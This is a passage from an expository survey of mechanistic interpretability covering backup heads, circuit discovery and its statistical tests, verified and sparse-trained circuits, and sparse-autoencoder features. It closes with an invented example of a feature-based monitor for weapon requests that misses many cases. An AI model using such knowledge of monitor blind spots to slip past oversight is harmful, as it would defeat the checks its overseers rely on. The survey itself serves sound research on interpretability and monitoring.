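Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner. Then m is 5 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5. The researcher meant to remove the signal but has inverted it and made it five times as strong. Replacing the neuron's output with an average usually has a smaller effect, but the dose still differs from one pair of statements to the next. This may explain some of the variation Rushing and Nanda found, since they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, which gives a different dose each time.

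### Do backup heads switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to the IOI task, dosing name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small. Ten of the heads that Wang and colleagues described come later in the network, where the dose can reach them. Seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest was the negative name-mover 10.7, with a slope of −0.89, followed by a backup head with −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that what others reported as backup is the release of a connection that was active from the start.

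Some of Gong and colleagues' own measurements support this. They reduced the name-movers' output in steps of a quarter and recorded how much removing a backup then lowered the margin. The drop was 0.047 in the intact model and 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 after the successive steps. These increases are almost equal, whereas a switch would produce a jump. Together, the eight backups contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the name-movers were removed.

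"Counterweight" is a slightly misleading term for a backup, because the backups as a group favour the right name in the intact model, as the figure of 0.57 shows. Their slopes are negative because their support for it shrinks as the name-movers' signal grows. Head 10.7, by contrast, works directly against the right name.

Both kinds of response contribute to the repair. The name-movers had supplied 2.52 of the margin, and the backups replaced 1.11 of that. The combined contribution of the 133 remaining heads, which include both negative name-movers, rose from −0.77 to +0.39. This gain of 1.17 made up for slightly more of the loss than the backups did, although none of these heads had been listed as backups.

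Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a similar mixture in the larger GPT-2 XL. After they removed ten heads that retrieve the name, the rest of the model repaired 0.97 of the margin. Negative heads suppressed the right name less, which accounted for 0.32 of this. Changes in all other heads and MLP blocks accounted for 0.51, and the rescaling of the stream for most of the rest.

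The two accounts still differ on individual heads. Gong and colleagues describe head 10.6 as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name-movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.012 for the same head, too small to distinguish from zero. Their methods differed: Gong and colleagues deleted the name-movers completely and measured only the head's direct contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues used moderate doses and also counted the head's effects through later parts of the network. When Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference point, the law held for all ten heads, so the result for 10.6 depends partly on the choice of method.

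Neither paper settles whether truly dormant backups exist in real models. The OR gate proves only that they could. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out the possibility that a part with almost no connection to the signal switches on when the signal fails.

### What this means for testing a head

If dormant backup heads exist, a head that can be removed without harm may be removable only while the other heads are working. The tester would have to repeat the test with other heads missing. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads, and the tester doesn't know in advance whether three is the right number to remove. Conditional co-ablation avoids this search only because someone specifies the main heads at the start.

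If the response is graded, the tester can learn more by reducing the signal in steps than by deleting it. In the OR gate, removing the backup lowers the output by 1 − q, so reducing the name-movers' signal, q, from 1 to 0.9 is enough to reveal an effect of 0.1. Removing the irrelevant head still has no effect. Small reductions would not reveal a backup that responded only when q fell below one half. Lowering the signal in steps to zero would reveal either type of backup and show which type it was.

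A measured slope is also more like a contract than a deletion result is, because it assumes that the incoming signal stays between its two natural values and predicts the component's average contribution at any dose in that range, including untested ones. However, such contracts are hard to combine. In models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both changed the later components by more than the sum of the separate effects. In GPT-2 small, the response of head 11.10 followed a curve until Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, because much of the signal reached 11.10 through 10.7. A slope measured for one head can therefore depend on whether another head is also controlled.

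The problem may also be less severe in larger models than results from GPT-2 small suggest. Gupta and colleagues compared six models from the Pythia family on the IOI task, after removing heads that contributed 0.5 to the margin. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss and ended with a slightly higher margin. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the margin fell by 0.38, which was much closer to what the heads had contributed. But the backup response in the larger models involved more heads. Covering 90 percent of the heads' positive response took one head in the model with 1 billion parameters and 34 in the model with 12 billion.

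## Circuits

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think produces one behaviour. Researchers often study a group of parts together because removing heads one at a time can hide what they do, as other heads may take over. Wang and colleagues, for example, studied the 26 heads that help GPT-2 small choose "Mary" as a group.

The connections run through the residual stream, which links every part to every later one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts the connections in several Pythia models. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, has 11,467, and a model with 24 layers of 16 heads has 80,581. A circuit keeps a small share of these connections.

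### Finding a circuit automatically

Researchers found the first circuits by hand, patching one part after another. Automatic methods also start from activation patching, which uses two inputs. These might be "Compute: 47 + 63 =" and a sum with a different answer, and researchers would measure how much patching changes the log-probability of "110".

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every part. *Attribution patching* instead estimates the effect of all parts at once:

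score = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the part's output on the original input, a′ is its output on the altered input, and L is the log-probability of the correct answer. The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which L changes when a changes slightly. Suppose a part outputs 2 on the first sum and 5 on the second, and L falls by 0.1 for each unit added to the output. The score is 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every part.

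The estimate is linear, so it can miss a part whose gradient happens to be near zero. For example, a slight change in the OR gate's backup does nothing while the name-movers work. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) refines the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses five points. It also uses relevance patching (RelP), which changes the rules for calculating gradients through the network's nonlinear steps. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring parts, for example the top 10 percent.

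A slower method, ACDC, tries removing each connection in turn and leaves it out if the model's predicted probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold. This takes one run per connection (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*). On a copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits of the same size in models with more than 160 million parameters. ACDC's circuits recovered 79 to 99 percent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered only 2 to 15 percent. EAP-IG ranks connections separately, so it can select ones that don't join up.

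### Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

A circuit is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. It is minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into three strict statistical tests:

- For sufficiency, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better than each other on a random example.
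- For necessity, the performance of what remains after removing the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- For minimality, every connection should matter more than a useless one. To find out how much a useless connection matters, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from one of them.

Of the six published circuits tested, two were synthetic, meaning researchers had built them into a model by hand, and these fitted the ideal well. The other four had been discovered in trained transformers, and none of them passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed two, and a circuit for completing documentation in Python code passed the minimality test. In two of the four, removing 20 percent of the connections made little difference. Even so, the discovered circuits did much better than random subsets of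 the network.

The result also depends on what replaces the ablated parts. According to Seth and colleagues, changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods.

It is harder to prove that a circuit is minimal than that it is sufficient. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) points out that one working example proves that some circuit of at most *k* parts is enough. Proving that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out every smaller circuit.

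### A boundary drawn by behaviour

Unlike a layer or a head, a circuit has no place in the network independent of the researcher's question. The researcher names a behaviour, selects parts by their effect on it, and then reports how strongly those parts affect it. This procedure appears to breach the boundary condition. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) also rules it out, with its rule that researchers should never choose where to intervene based on the outcome of the intervention.

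Testing a circuit on examples that weren't used to select it solves the simplest version of this problem. Li and Subramani selected each circuit on 1,000 examples and tested it on 200 others. The circuit was a fixed list of parts by the time it was tested, so its boundary was as definite as that of a function a programmer makes by grouping existing lines of code.

But testing a circuit on fresh examples can't establish that the model itself uses the selected parts. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) demonstrated this with small models trained on simple stories. Given a sentence that begins "when Rita" and describes what Rita does, the model should continue with "she". Drori searched for a circuit that did this and found one with about 10 nodes, where a node is a single neuron or a single channel of a head or the residual stream. Drori then changed the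 target to a nonsense answer, "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The same search found about 30 nodes that gave this answer more than 95 percent of the time.

The model had no reason to have learned that rule, but the search had so many nodes to choose from that it could produce the behaviour by choosing which ones to delete. A circuit can therefore have a fixed boundary and still contain a mechanism that exists only after the deletions, so researchers have to compare the circuit with the complete model as well as check its score on the task.

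Xu's method separates selection from testing more fully. It first groups heads that tend to be active together, then ablates each group, so a proposed group can fail the test. In OLMoE, a model that sends different tokens through different sub-networks, ablating one proposed group had a very different effect from ablating random groups, but in the wrong direction. Xu counts this as evidence against treating heads that are active together as a circuit.

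### Recurrence and specificity

Necessity and sufficiency leave open whether the model uses the same circuit for each example of a task, and whether that circuit has anything to do with this task in particular. Li and Subramani measured both. Their six tasks were:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating true-or-false expressions
- the IOI task
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage
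- answering easy school science questions
- answering harder science questions

They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

In the main results, the circuit for a single example is the top-scoring 10 percent of the parts. The circuit for a task consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. The first measure is

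recurrence = average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit

The second measure compares the damage from removing different circuits. Let fall(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A, in percentage points, after removing task B's circuit. Then

specificity gap = fall(A, A) − average of fall(A, B) over the other five tasks

If the gap is zero, removing the addition circuit harms addition no more than removing the circuit for science questions does.

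As a control, Li and Subramani also removed a random set of parts from outside the circuit, with the same size and mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of this set, as a fraction of the original accuracy.

They applied the measures to circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks, and again to circuits made of individual neurons. The table gives the median for recurrence and the mean for the other two measures.

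| Parts and discovery method | Recurrence | Specificity gap | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 0.56 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 0.11 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 0.49 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 0.50 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples, but ablating them harms their own task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit does. Ablating neuron circuits does much more damage to their own task, but few of the same neurons recur across examples. The contrast holds when units are ablated to an average instead of zero, which changes the four gaps to 1.6, 6.9, 36.1 and 30.7 points.

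The components of the larger-grained circuits explain much of their behaviour. In Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG's circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for a single example contains on average at least 20 of the 26 MLP blocks, whatever the task. A selection that includes most of the MLP blocks is bound to recur, and removing it would damage almost anything the model does. It also undermines the control, because if a circuit contains every MLP block, the random set outside it contains none. The high necessity score may therefore partly reflect how much a model depends on its MLP blocks.

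Removing the parts that belong to one task's circuit but not to another's generally harmed the other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. The exception was addition, where the parts exclusive to its circuit accounted for 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

Neuron circuits also have an exception, since removing the neurons that recur across IOI sentences left accuracy on that task unchanged. When a stricter rule required a neuron to appear in three-quarters of the examples, recurrence fell below 2 percent.

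### Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of labelled directions, called features. Li and Subramani tested whether circuits made of these features combine recurrence with specificity. They ran the experiment on only one of their five models, Gemma 2 2B, and found that feature circuits resemble neuron circuits. Average recurrence was 17.3 percent for features and 9.4 percent for neurons, compared with 91 to 100 percent for heads and MLP blocks, depending on the task. Addition alone accounted for most of the features' advantage over neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3 percent of the original accuracy for features and 29.7 percent for neurons.

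Circuits built from features did turn out smaller, with an average of 226 features instead of 2,242 neurons. But even on size the evidence is mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits built from these features.

The IOI results suggest why recurrence does not imply specificity. Removing the 256 features that recurred across sentences left the model's accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each sentence's own top-scoring features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from one sentence to the next. Testing only the recurring features would therefore miss the ones that pick out the name.

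None of these experiments covers models above 4 billion parameters or tasks that take several steps. A larger model might have enough capacity for circuits that both recur and are specific to one task.

### Shared machinery, or an unstable method?

The two discovery methods also disagree about which parts belong to a circuit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the total number of distinct parts. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so it is hard to say that either method has found *the* addition circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also compared methods and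 found that none produced consistently less variable circuits than the others.

Overlap between tasks need not be a fault, however. Li and Subramani point out that a model may reuse the same parts because they are useful for many purposes, and that this might even help it handle new tasks. Similarly, every part of a hospital's software can use the same function to read dates, and a programmer can still test that function alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six tasks' circuits share 17 parts: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the start of the text, and the other two attend to the relevant words in every task.

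If several tasks share the 14 MLP blocks, "addition circuit" is the wrong name for them, and measuring damage to addition is the wrong way to test them. They would need a specification that covers all the tasks they serve, and nobody has written one so far. Two tasks can also depend on the same part even if the model solves them by different methods, because the model can do very little without that part.

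Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that differences between circuits may not be much cause for concern, because many circuits can express one mechanism. They studied a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to answer D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed condition in which words appeared about as often as in ordinary text. ACDC produced 75 circuits, one for each of three draws of words per condition in each of five Pythia models.

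Circuits for different word-frequency bands contained different connections, and circuits for rare words were larger. When the researchers tested every circuit on every band, connections found for only one band also helped on the others, so the differences between circuits don't show that the model copied rare and common words in different ways. In the four models larger than 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within a single band found different circuits that did the same job.

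To check that the procedure does not always find "one mechanism", the study also applied it to small transformers trained on a task with two rules. The models had to copy from the prompt when given one cue and answer from memory when given another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of parts in six of these models, and the procedure detected the difference in all six.

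This partly answers the worry about stability. If several circuits perform the same task, a disagreement between two lists of parts doesn't prove that either is wrong. A tester could treat the connections that appear in most searches as the candidate unit. But the evidence comes from copying and a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, with circuits made of heads and MLP blocks. It doesn't show that the neurons that vary between Li and Subramani's examples are interchangeable.

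The experiment also showed that many studies score circuits generously. They select certain connections but, when testing the circuit, keep every outgoing connection of each part involved. Keeping only the selected connections lowered accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A claim that a circuit is sufficient therefore means little unless it specifies which connections were kept during the test.

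### Mechanistic unit tests

In 2026, *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposed "mechanistic unit tests", a set of controls for claims that a circuit or feature produces a behaviour. The paper starts from the premise that a change in the target behaviour is weak evidence for such a claim, because a crude intervention can also cause that change.

Take an invented claim that five attention heads handle negation when a model judges restaurant reviews. The protocol asks four things of it.

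- *Reworded inputs.* Ablating the heads should have the same effect on "the soup was not good" and "I didn't think the soup was good". If it works only for the first sentence, the heads may be responding to a sentence pattern.
- *Matched negatives.* "The soup was notably good" looks similar but contains no negation, so ablating the heads should leave the judgement alone.
- *Off-target damage.* The ablation shouldn't make the model worse at arithmetic or spelling.
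- *Cheap baselines.* The five heads should do better than five heads chosen by some quick and simple method.

A stronger intervention usually has more effect on everything, so the protocol plots the effect on the target against the damage elsewhere at several strengths. The protocol's term for this curve is a specificity frontier. A convincing circuit gives more of the wanted effect than the baselines do for the same amount of damage.

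The evidence for the protocol is still limited to a controlled case study and a small pilot with DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2. In these studies, evidence from the target behaviour alone did not reveal failures involving particular words and negation.

Even so, the protocol comes closer to unit testing than ordinary ablation does, because researchers specify in advance which results would refute the claim. Li and Subramani's work on the specificity gap in effect applies the third check on a large scale, and most circuits of heads and MLP blocks would fail it. The fourth check is harder to do fairly than it sounds. *What Would Falsify It?* reports that interventions scaled to the same nominal size changed the model's internal state by different amounts. A baseline with the same nominal budget may therefore change the state more or less than the intervention it is compared with,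 so researchers should also measure the actual change.

These tests still run inside the whole model. Passing all four would support a claim such as "these heads carry negation in restaurant reviews". Showing that the whole model always handles negation correctly would require much more evidence, including some account of every other route by which the word "not" can affect the answer.

### Circuits with proofs

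All the tests so far use samples of inputs, so a circuit may agree with its model on each sample and disagree on an input close by. Hadad and colleagues use neural-network verifiers to close this gap. Their method can provide three guarantees:

- *Input robustness.* With everything outside the circuit fixed at constant values, the circuit's scores stay within a tolerance δ of the full model's scores for every input in a stated region.
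- *Patching robustness.* The circuit stays within δ of the model on given inputs, even when the parts outside it take any values they could have for inputs in the region.
- *Minimality.* The circuit contains nothing superfluous, in one of four senses.

To prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues combine a copy of the circuit with the full network and feed both the same input. The combination is itself a neural network, so a verifier can check whether their scores ever differ by more than δ. The search starts with the full network and tries deleting one part at a time, keeping each deletion only if the verifier can still prove that the scores differ by no more than δ.

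They tested this on four image networks: one for handwritten digits (MNIST), one for small photographs (CIFAR-10), one for traffic signs (GTSRB) and the taxiway network TaxiNet. For comparison, they ran the same search with sampled inputs instead of proofs. In the table, "agrees throughout" is the share of sampled circuits that stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Network | Parts, sampled circuit | Agrees throughout | Parts, proved circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
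|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

By construction, all the proved circuits agree throughout. They are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits. Those took less than a second to find, but most of them did not agree throughout.

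A toy network shows why minimality needs four senses. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The network combines all six parts with ⊕, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Any value that occurs twice cancels out, so the answer is always x₂.

| Sense of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
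| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one part breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer parts works | v₁ |

In the second row, removing either v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working, so someone who tests parts one at a time would wrongly conclude that both are needed. The circuits in the last two rows share no parts but compute exactly the same thing, so even a proof of subset-minimality would not identify a unique circuit.

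A proof of input robustness can help prove a claim about the whole network. Each of the full model's scores lies within δ of the circuit's throughout the region. If an engineer has proved that the circuit's score for "stop sign" exceeds every other score by more than 2δ there, the full model must also classify every input in the region as "stop sign". This composition rule from circuit to network is valid, but it saves little work because the verifier had to analyse the full network to prove that the two agree.

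Results from verifiers hold only inside the stated region, which in this case means small neighbourhoods around chosen images. Nobody has used the method to prove anything about a circuit in a large language model.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Developers can train a network in a way that encourages separable circuits, instead of searching for them in a finished network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream.

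Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The sparse circuits were sufficient for the tasks, because they preserved performance on their own, and necessary, because removing their few nodes from the full model severely damaged performance.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether the model ends quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron's activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model has to close the quotation. The circuit's four main components have a fairly narrow interface in software terms, with 41 connections to the rest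 of the network, of which this circuit uses nine.

Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text, so a higher average indicates a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues predicted two failures from this mechanism. A very long list should dilute the average until the model misses the inner list, and stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model treat a single list as nested. The complete model made both mistakes, and dilution also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding one part of the model thus led to correct predictions about the whole model on new kinds of input, which a unit test should make possible.

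In Drori's replication, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two of three tasks, though the advantage was weaker on the third. But some nodes changed their role when the rest of the network was removed, which is a reason for caution. One node was active for men's names in the full model but for women's names in the circuit.

Some circuits also followed a different rule from the model's. Drori used sentences in which the correct pronoun, "him" or "her", matched the first of two names, and searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. Choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name works just as well on those sentences, but always fails on sentences with two men or two women. The full model got 81 percent of these same-sex sentences right. Of 100 searches, 77 produced a circuit that did well on the original sentences, but many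 of these circuits failed almost completely on the same-sex ones.

Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Drori accepts that using averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism concerns the search for circuits, not the sparse training. Even a small, readable circuit may misrepresent the model that contains it.

Developers can also limit how many neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block, only eight of which could be active at a time. For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons reproduced 95 percent of the probability the model gave to "eat". Removing those 11 reduced the probability to about a fifth of its original value. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50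 or fewer neurons were enough to reach 95 percent, and the median was 12. Each circuit explains a single prediction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same neurons recur for similar sentences.

However, Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. They doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones, and they had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Limiting the number of active neurons may require less extra computing power. When Korznikov and colleagues cut that number from 64 to eight, their models needed MLP blocks about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well, but all of those models were tiny.

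Sparse training designs a network's wiring but not the functions that the wiring performs. Gao and colleagues did not specify a quotation-mark detector or its output in advance. They worked these out after training, which took about a day for each circuit they studied by hand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, but also that circuits can overlap, since a single weight can take part in many of them and contribute differently to each.

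For powerful models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse partner that covers only a narrow and important subject, such as deception or refusal. Learned translations, which they call bridges, would link the partner's internal states to those of the ordinary model. In an early trial with a four-layer model, they changed the sparse partner's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A second trial, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

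## Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

In the sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained, one neuron detects quotation marks, and a tester could specify what it does in one sentence. Neurons in ordinary language models would make excellent units if they were all this easy to specify, because the architecture fixes their boundaries and each returns a single number. Researchers first hoped to use neurons as units, but found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

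### Superposition

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues measured this mixing in GPT-2 in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), where "neuron" means any single number in a layer's output. They listed the 30 percent of neurons most active on favourable film reviews and the 30 percent most active on unfavourable ones. The two lists overlapped by more than 60 percent, while random lists would overlap by about 30 percent.

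The usual explanation is *superposition*: a model represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so the concepts have to share. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, trace the idea to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is about cats, tax or rain. It can give each concept its own direction:

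cats = (1, 0), tax = (−0.5, 0.87), rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying the stored vector by that concept's direction, entry by entry, adding up the products, and treating a negative total as zero. For a text about cats, the stored vector is (1, 0). The totals are 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, so the layer correctly detects only cats. For a text about all three, the directions add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The scheme works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

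The first of the two numbers is 1 for cats and −0.5 for both tax and rain. It therefore responds to all three concepts, even though the model stores each one in a definite direction.

Haider and colleagues found that concepts sharing a neuron often occupy different ranges of its values. Changing the neuron only when its value was in one concept's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than switching it off completely. Most researchers have instead looked for directions in activation space.

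### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) to find such directions. An SAE's input x is the vector at one place in the language model, such as the 768 numbers of GPT-2 small's residual stream after a certain layer. The SAE turns x into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The function σ replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to make this loss small:

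loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the entries of f, and λ sets its weight. The penalty pushes the SAE to represent each x with few non-zero entries. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

A *feature* is one entry of f together with its column of W_dec. The encoder determines when the feature fires, meaning that its entry is above zero, and the column is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. If three features fire, the result might be

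x̂ = 4.1 d₁₇ + 2.0 d₃₀₅ + 0.6 d₉₀₁₁ + b_dec

where d₁₇ is the direction of feature 17. Leask and colleagues studied eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. On average, only 35 to 44 features fired at each token, whatever the size of the dictionary.

A feature is part of the SAE, which approximates the language model, whereas a head or a neuron is part of the model itself. No feature captures what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

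Features come without names. Someone, nowadays usually another language model, reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a label such as "legal disclaimers". To use the label as a specification, a tester needs to ask three separate questions:

- Does the feature fire only on its concept?
- Does it fire whenever the concept is present?
- Does changing the feature change the model's behaviour as the label predicts?

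### Firing only on the concept

Researchers usually automate this test. One language model writes the label, and another uses it to predict whether the feature will fire on further texts. Zhang and Wang point out that this can miss a second meaning. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, both of which are rare. If none of the randomly chosen test texts mentions either, the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score, because the right prediction is "does not fire" every time.

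Zhang and Wang's own test uses three texts per question, on which a feature fires weakly, moderately and strongly. A language model must order the texts by how strongly the feature fires, using only the feature's label. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Zhang and Wang ran the test on more than 600 SAEs and ranked the features by *dominance*, a feature's average share of all the activity in its SAE. The model ordered the texts correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent of the time for the rest.

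That gap is small, and a low score can come from a poor label as well as from a feature with mixed meanings. But the gap persisted when different models wrote and judged the labels, and dominant features also did worse in synthetic SAEs where the true concepts were known. So the features that account for most of the activity seem slightly harder to describe than the others. Even at the better score, the labels led to the wrong order more than a third of the time.

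A feature can also respond to a word that often appears with a concept, rather than to the concept itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of "wait", which is common when models reason in writing and rare elsewhere. A feature that fires on this word will distinguish reasoning from other text quite well, so a tester might label it "reasoning". Testing it on sentences such as "Wait for the bus" would reveal the mistake, because the feature would fire even though they contain no reasoning.

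### Firing whenever the concept is present

The texts on which a feature fires don't show where it should have fired but didn't. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the first letter of a word, a concept for which the right answer is always known. In an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such words but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. Feature 1085 responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants.

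Chanin and colleagues found that feature 1085, the feature for "short", had taken over part of the job of the feature for S, which they call *feature absorption*. The model could still name the first letter of "short", but removing feature 1085 greatly weakened that ability. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" direction out of feature 1085, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

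The sparsity penalty causes this. Every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S, so an SAE that kept the two concepts separate would activate two features for it. An SAE can get the same reconstruction from one feature by adding the S direction to the direction for "short" and leaving the general S feature inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the loss whenever one concept implies another. They also trained a tiny SAE on four invented features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another.

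The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had published. Changing the sparsity did not eliminate it. SAEs with few active features tended to have letter features that were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words. SAEs with many active features tended to have letter features that missed fewer words but were wrong more often. None did as well as a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations with labelled words.

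Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, extended the test to concepts without a known answer. They showed a language model the texts on which a feature fires, without a label, and asked it for ten similar texts. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts on which it fires. In an SAE with about a million features, most had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on the automated test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

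Flaws in the new texts did not explain why some of them failed to trigger a feature. In a blind comparison, people judged 79 percent of the failed texts to be indistinguishable from the feature's usual triggers, compared with 83 percent of genuine triggers.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These averages leave out features that fired too rarely to test or that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text. Such features made up 51 percent of the sample in the smaller SAEs and 79 percent in the largest.

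### What silence is worth

Suppose a company monitors its chatbot with a feature labelled "request for a weapon". In this invented example, 1 percent of inputs contain such a request. The feature fires on 70 percent of those and on 0.1 percent of the rest. For 100,000 inputs, that gives:

| | Request present | No request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 700 | 99 | 799 |
| Feature silent | 300 | 98,901 | 99,201 |

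The feature's firing is strong evidence that the input contains a request, because it raises the chance from 1 percent to 700/799, or about 88 percent. If the feature doesn't fire, the chance falls only to 300/99,201, or about 0.3 percent, so not firing is weak evidence that the request is absent.

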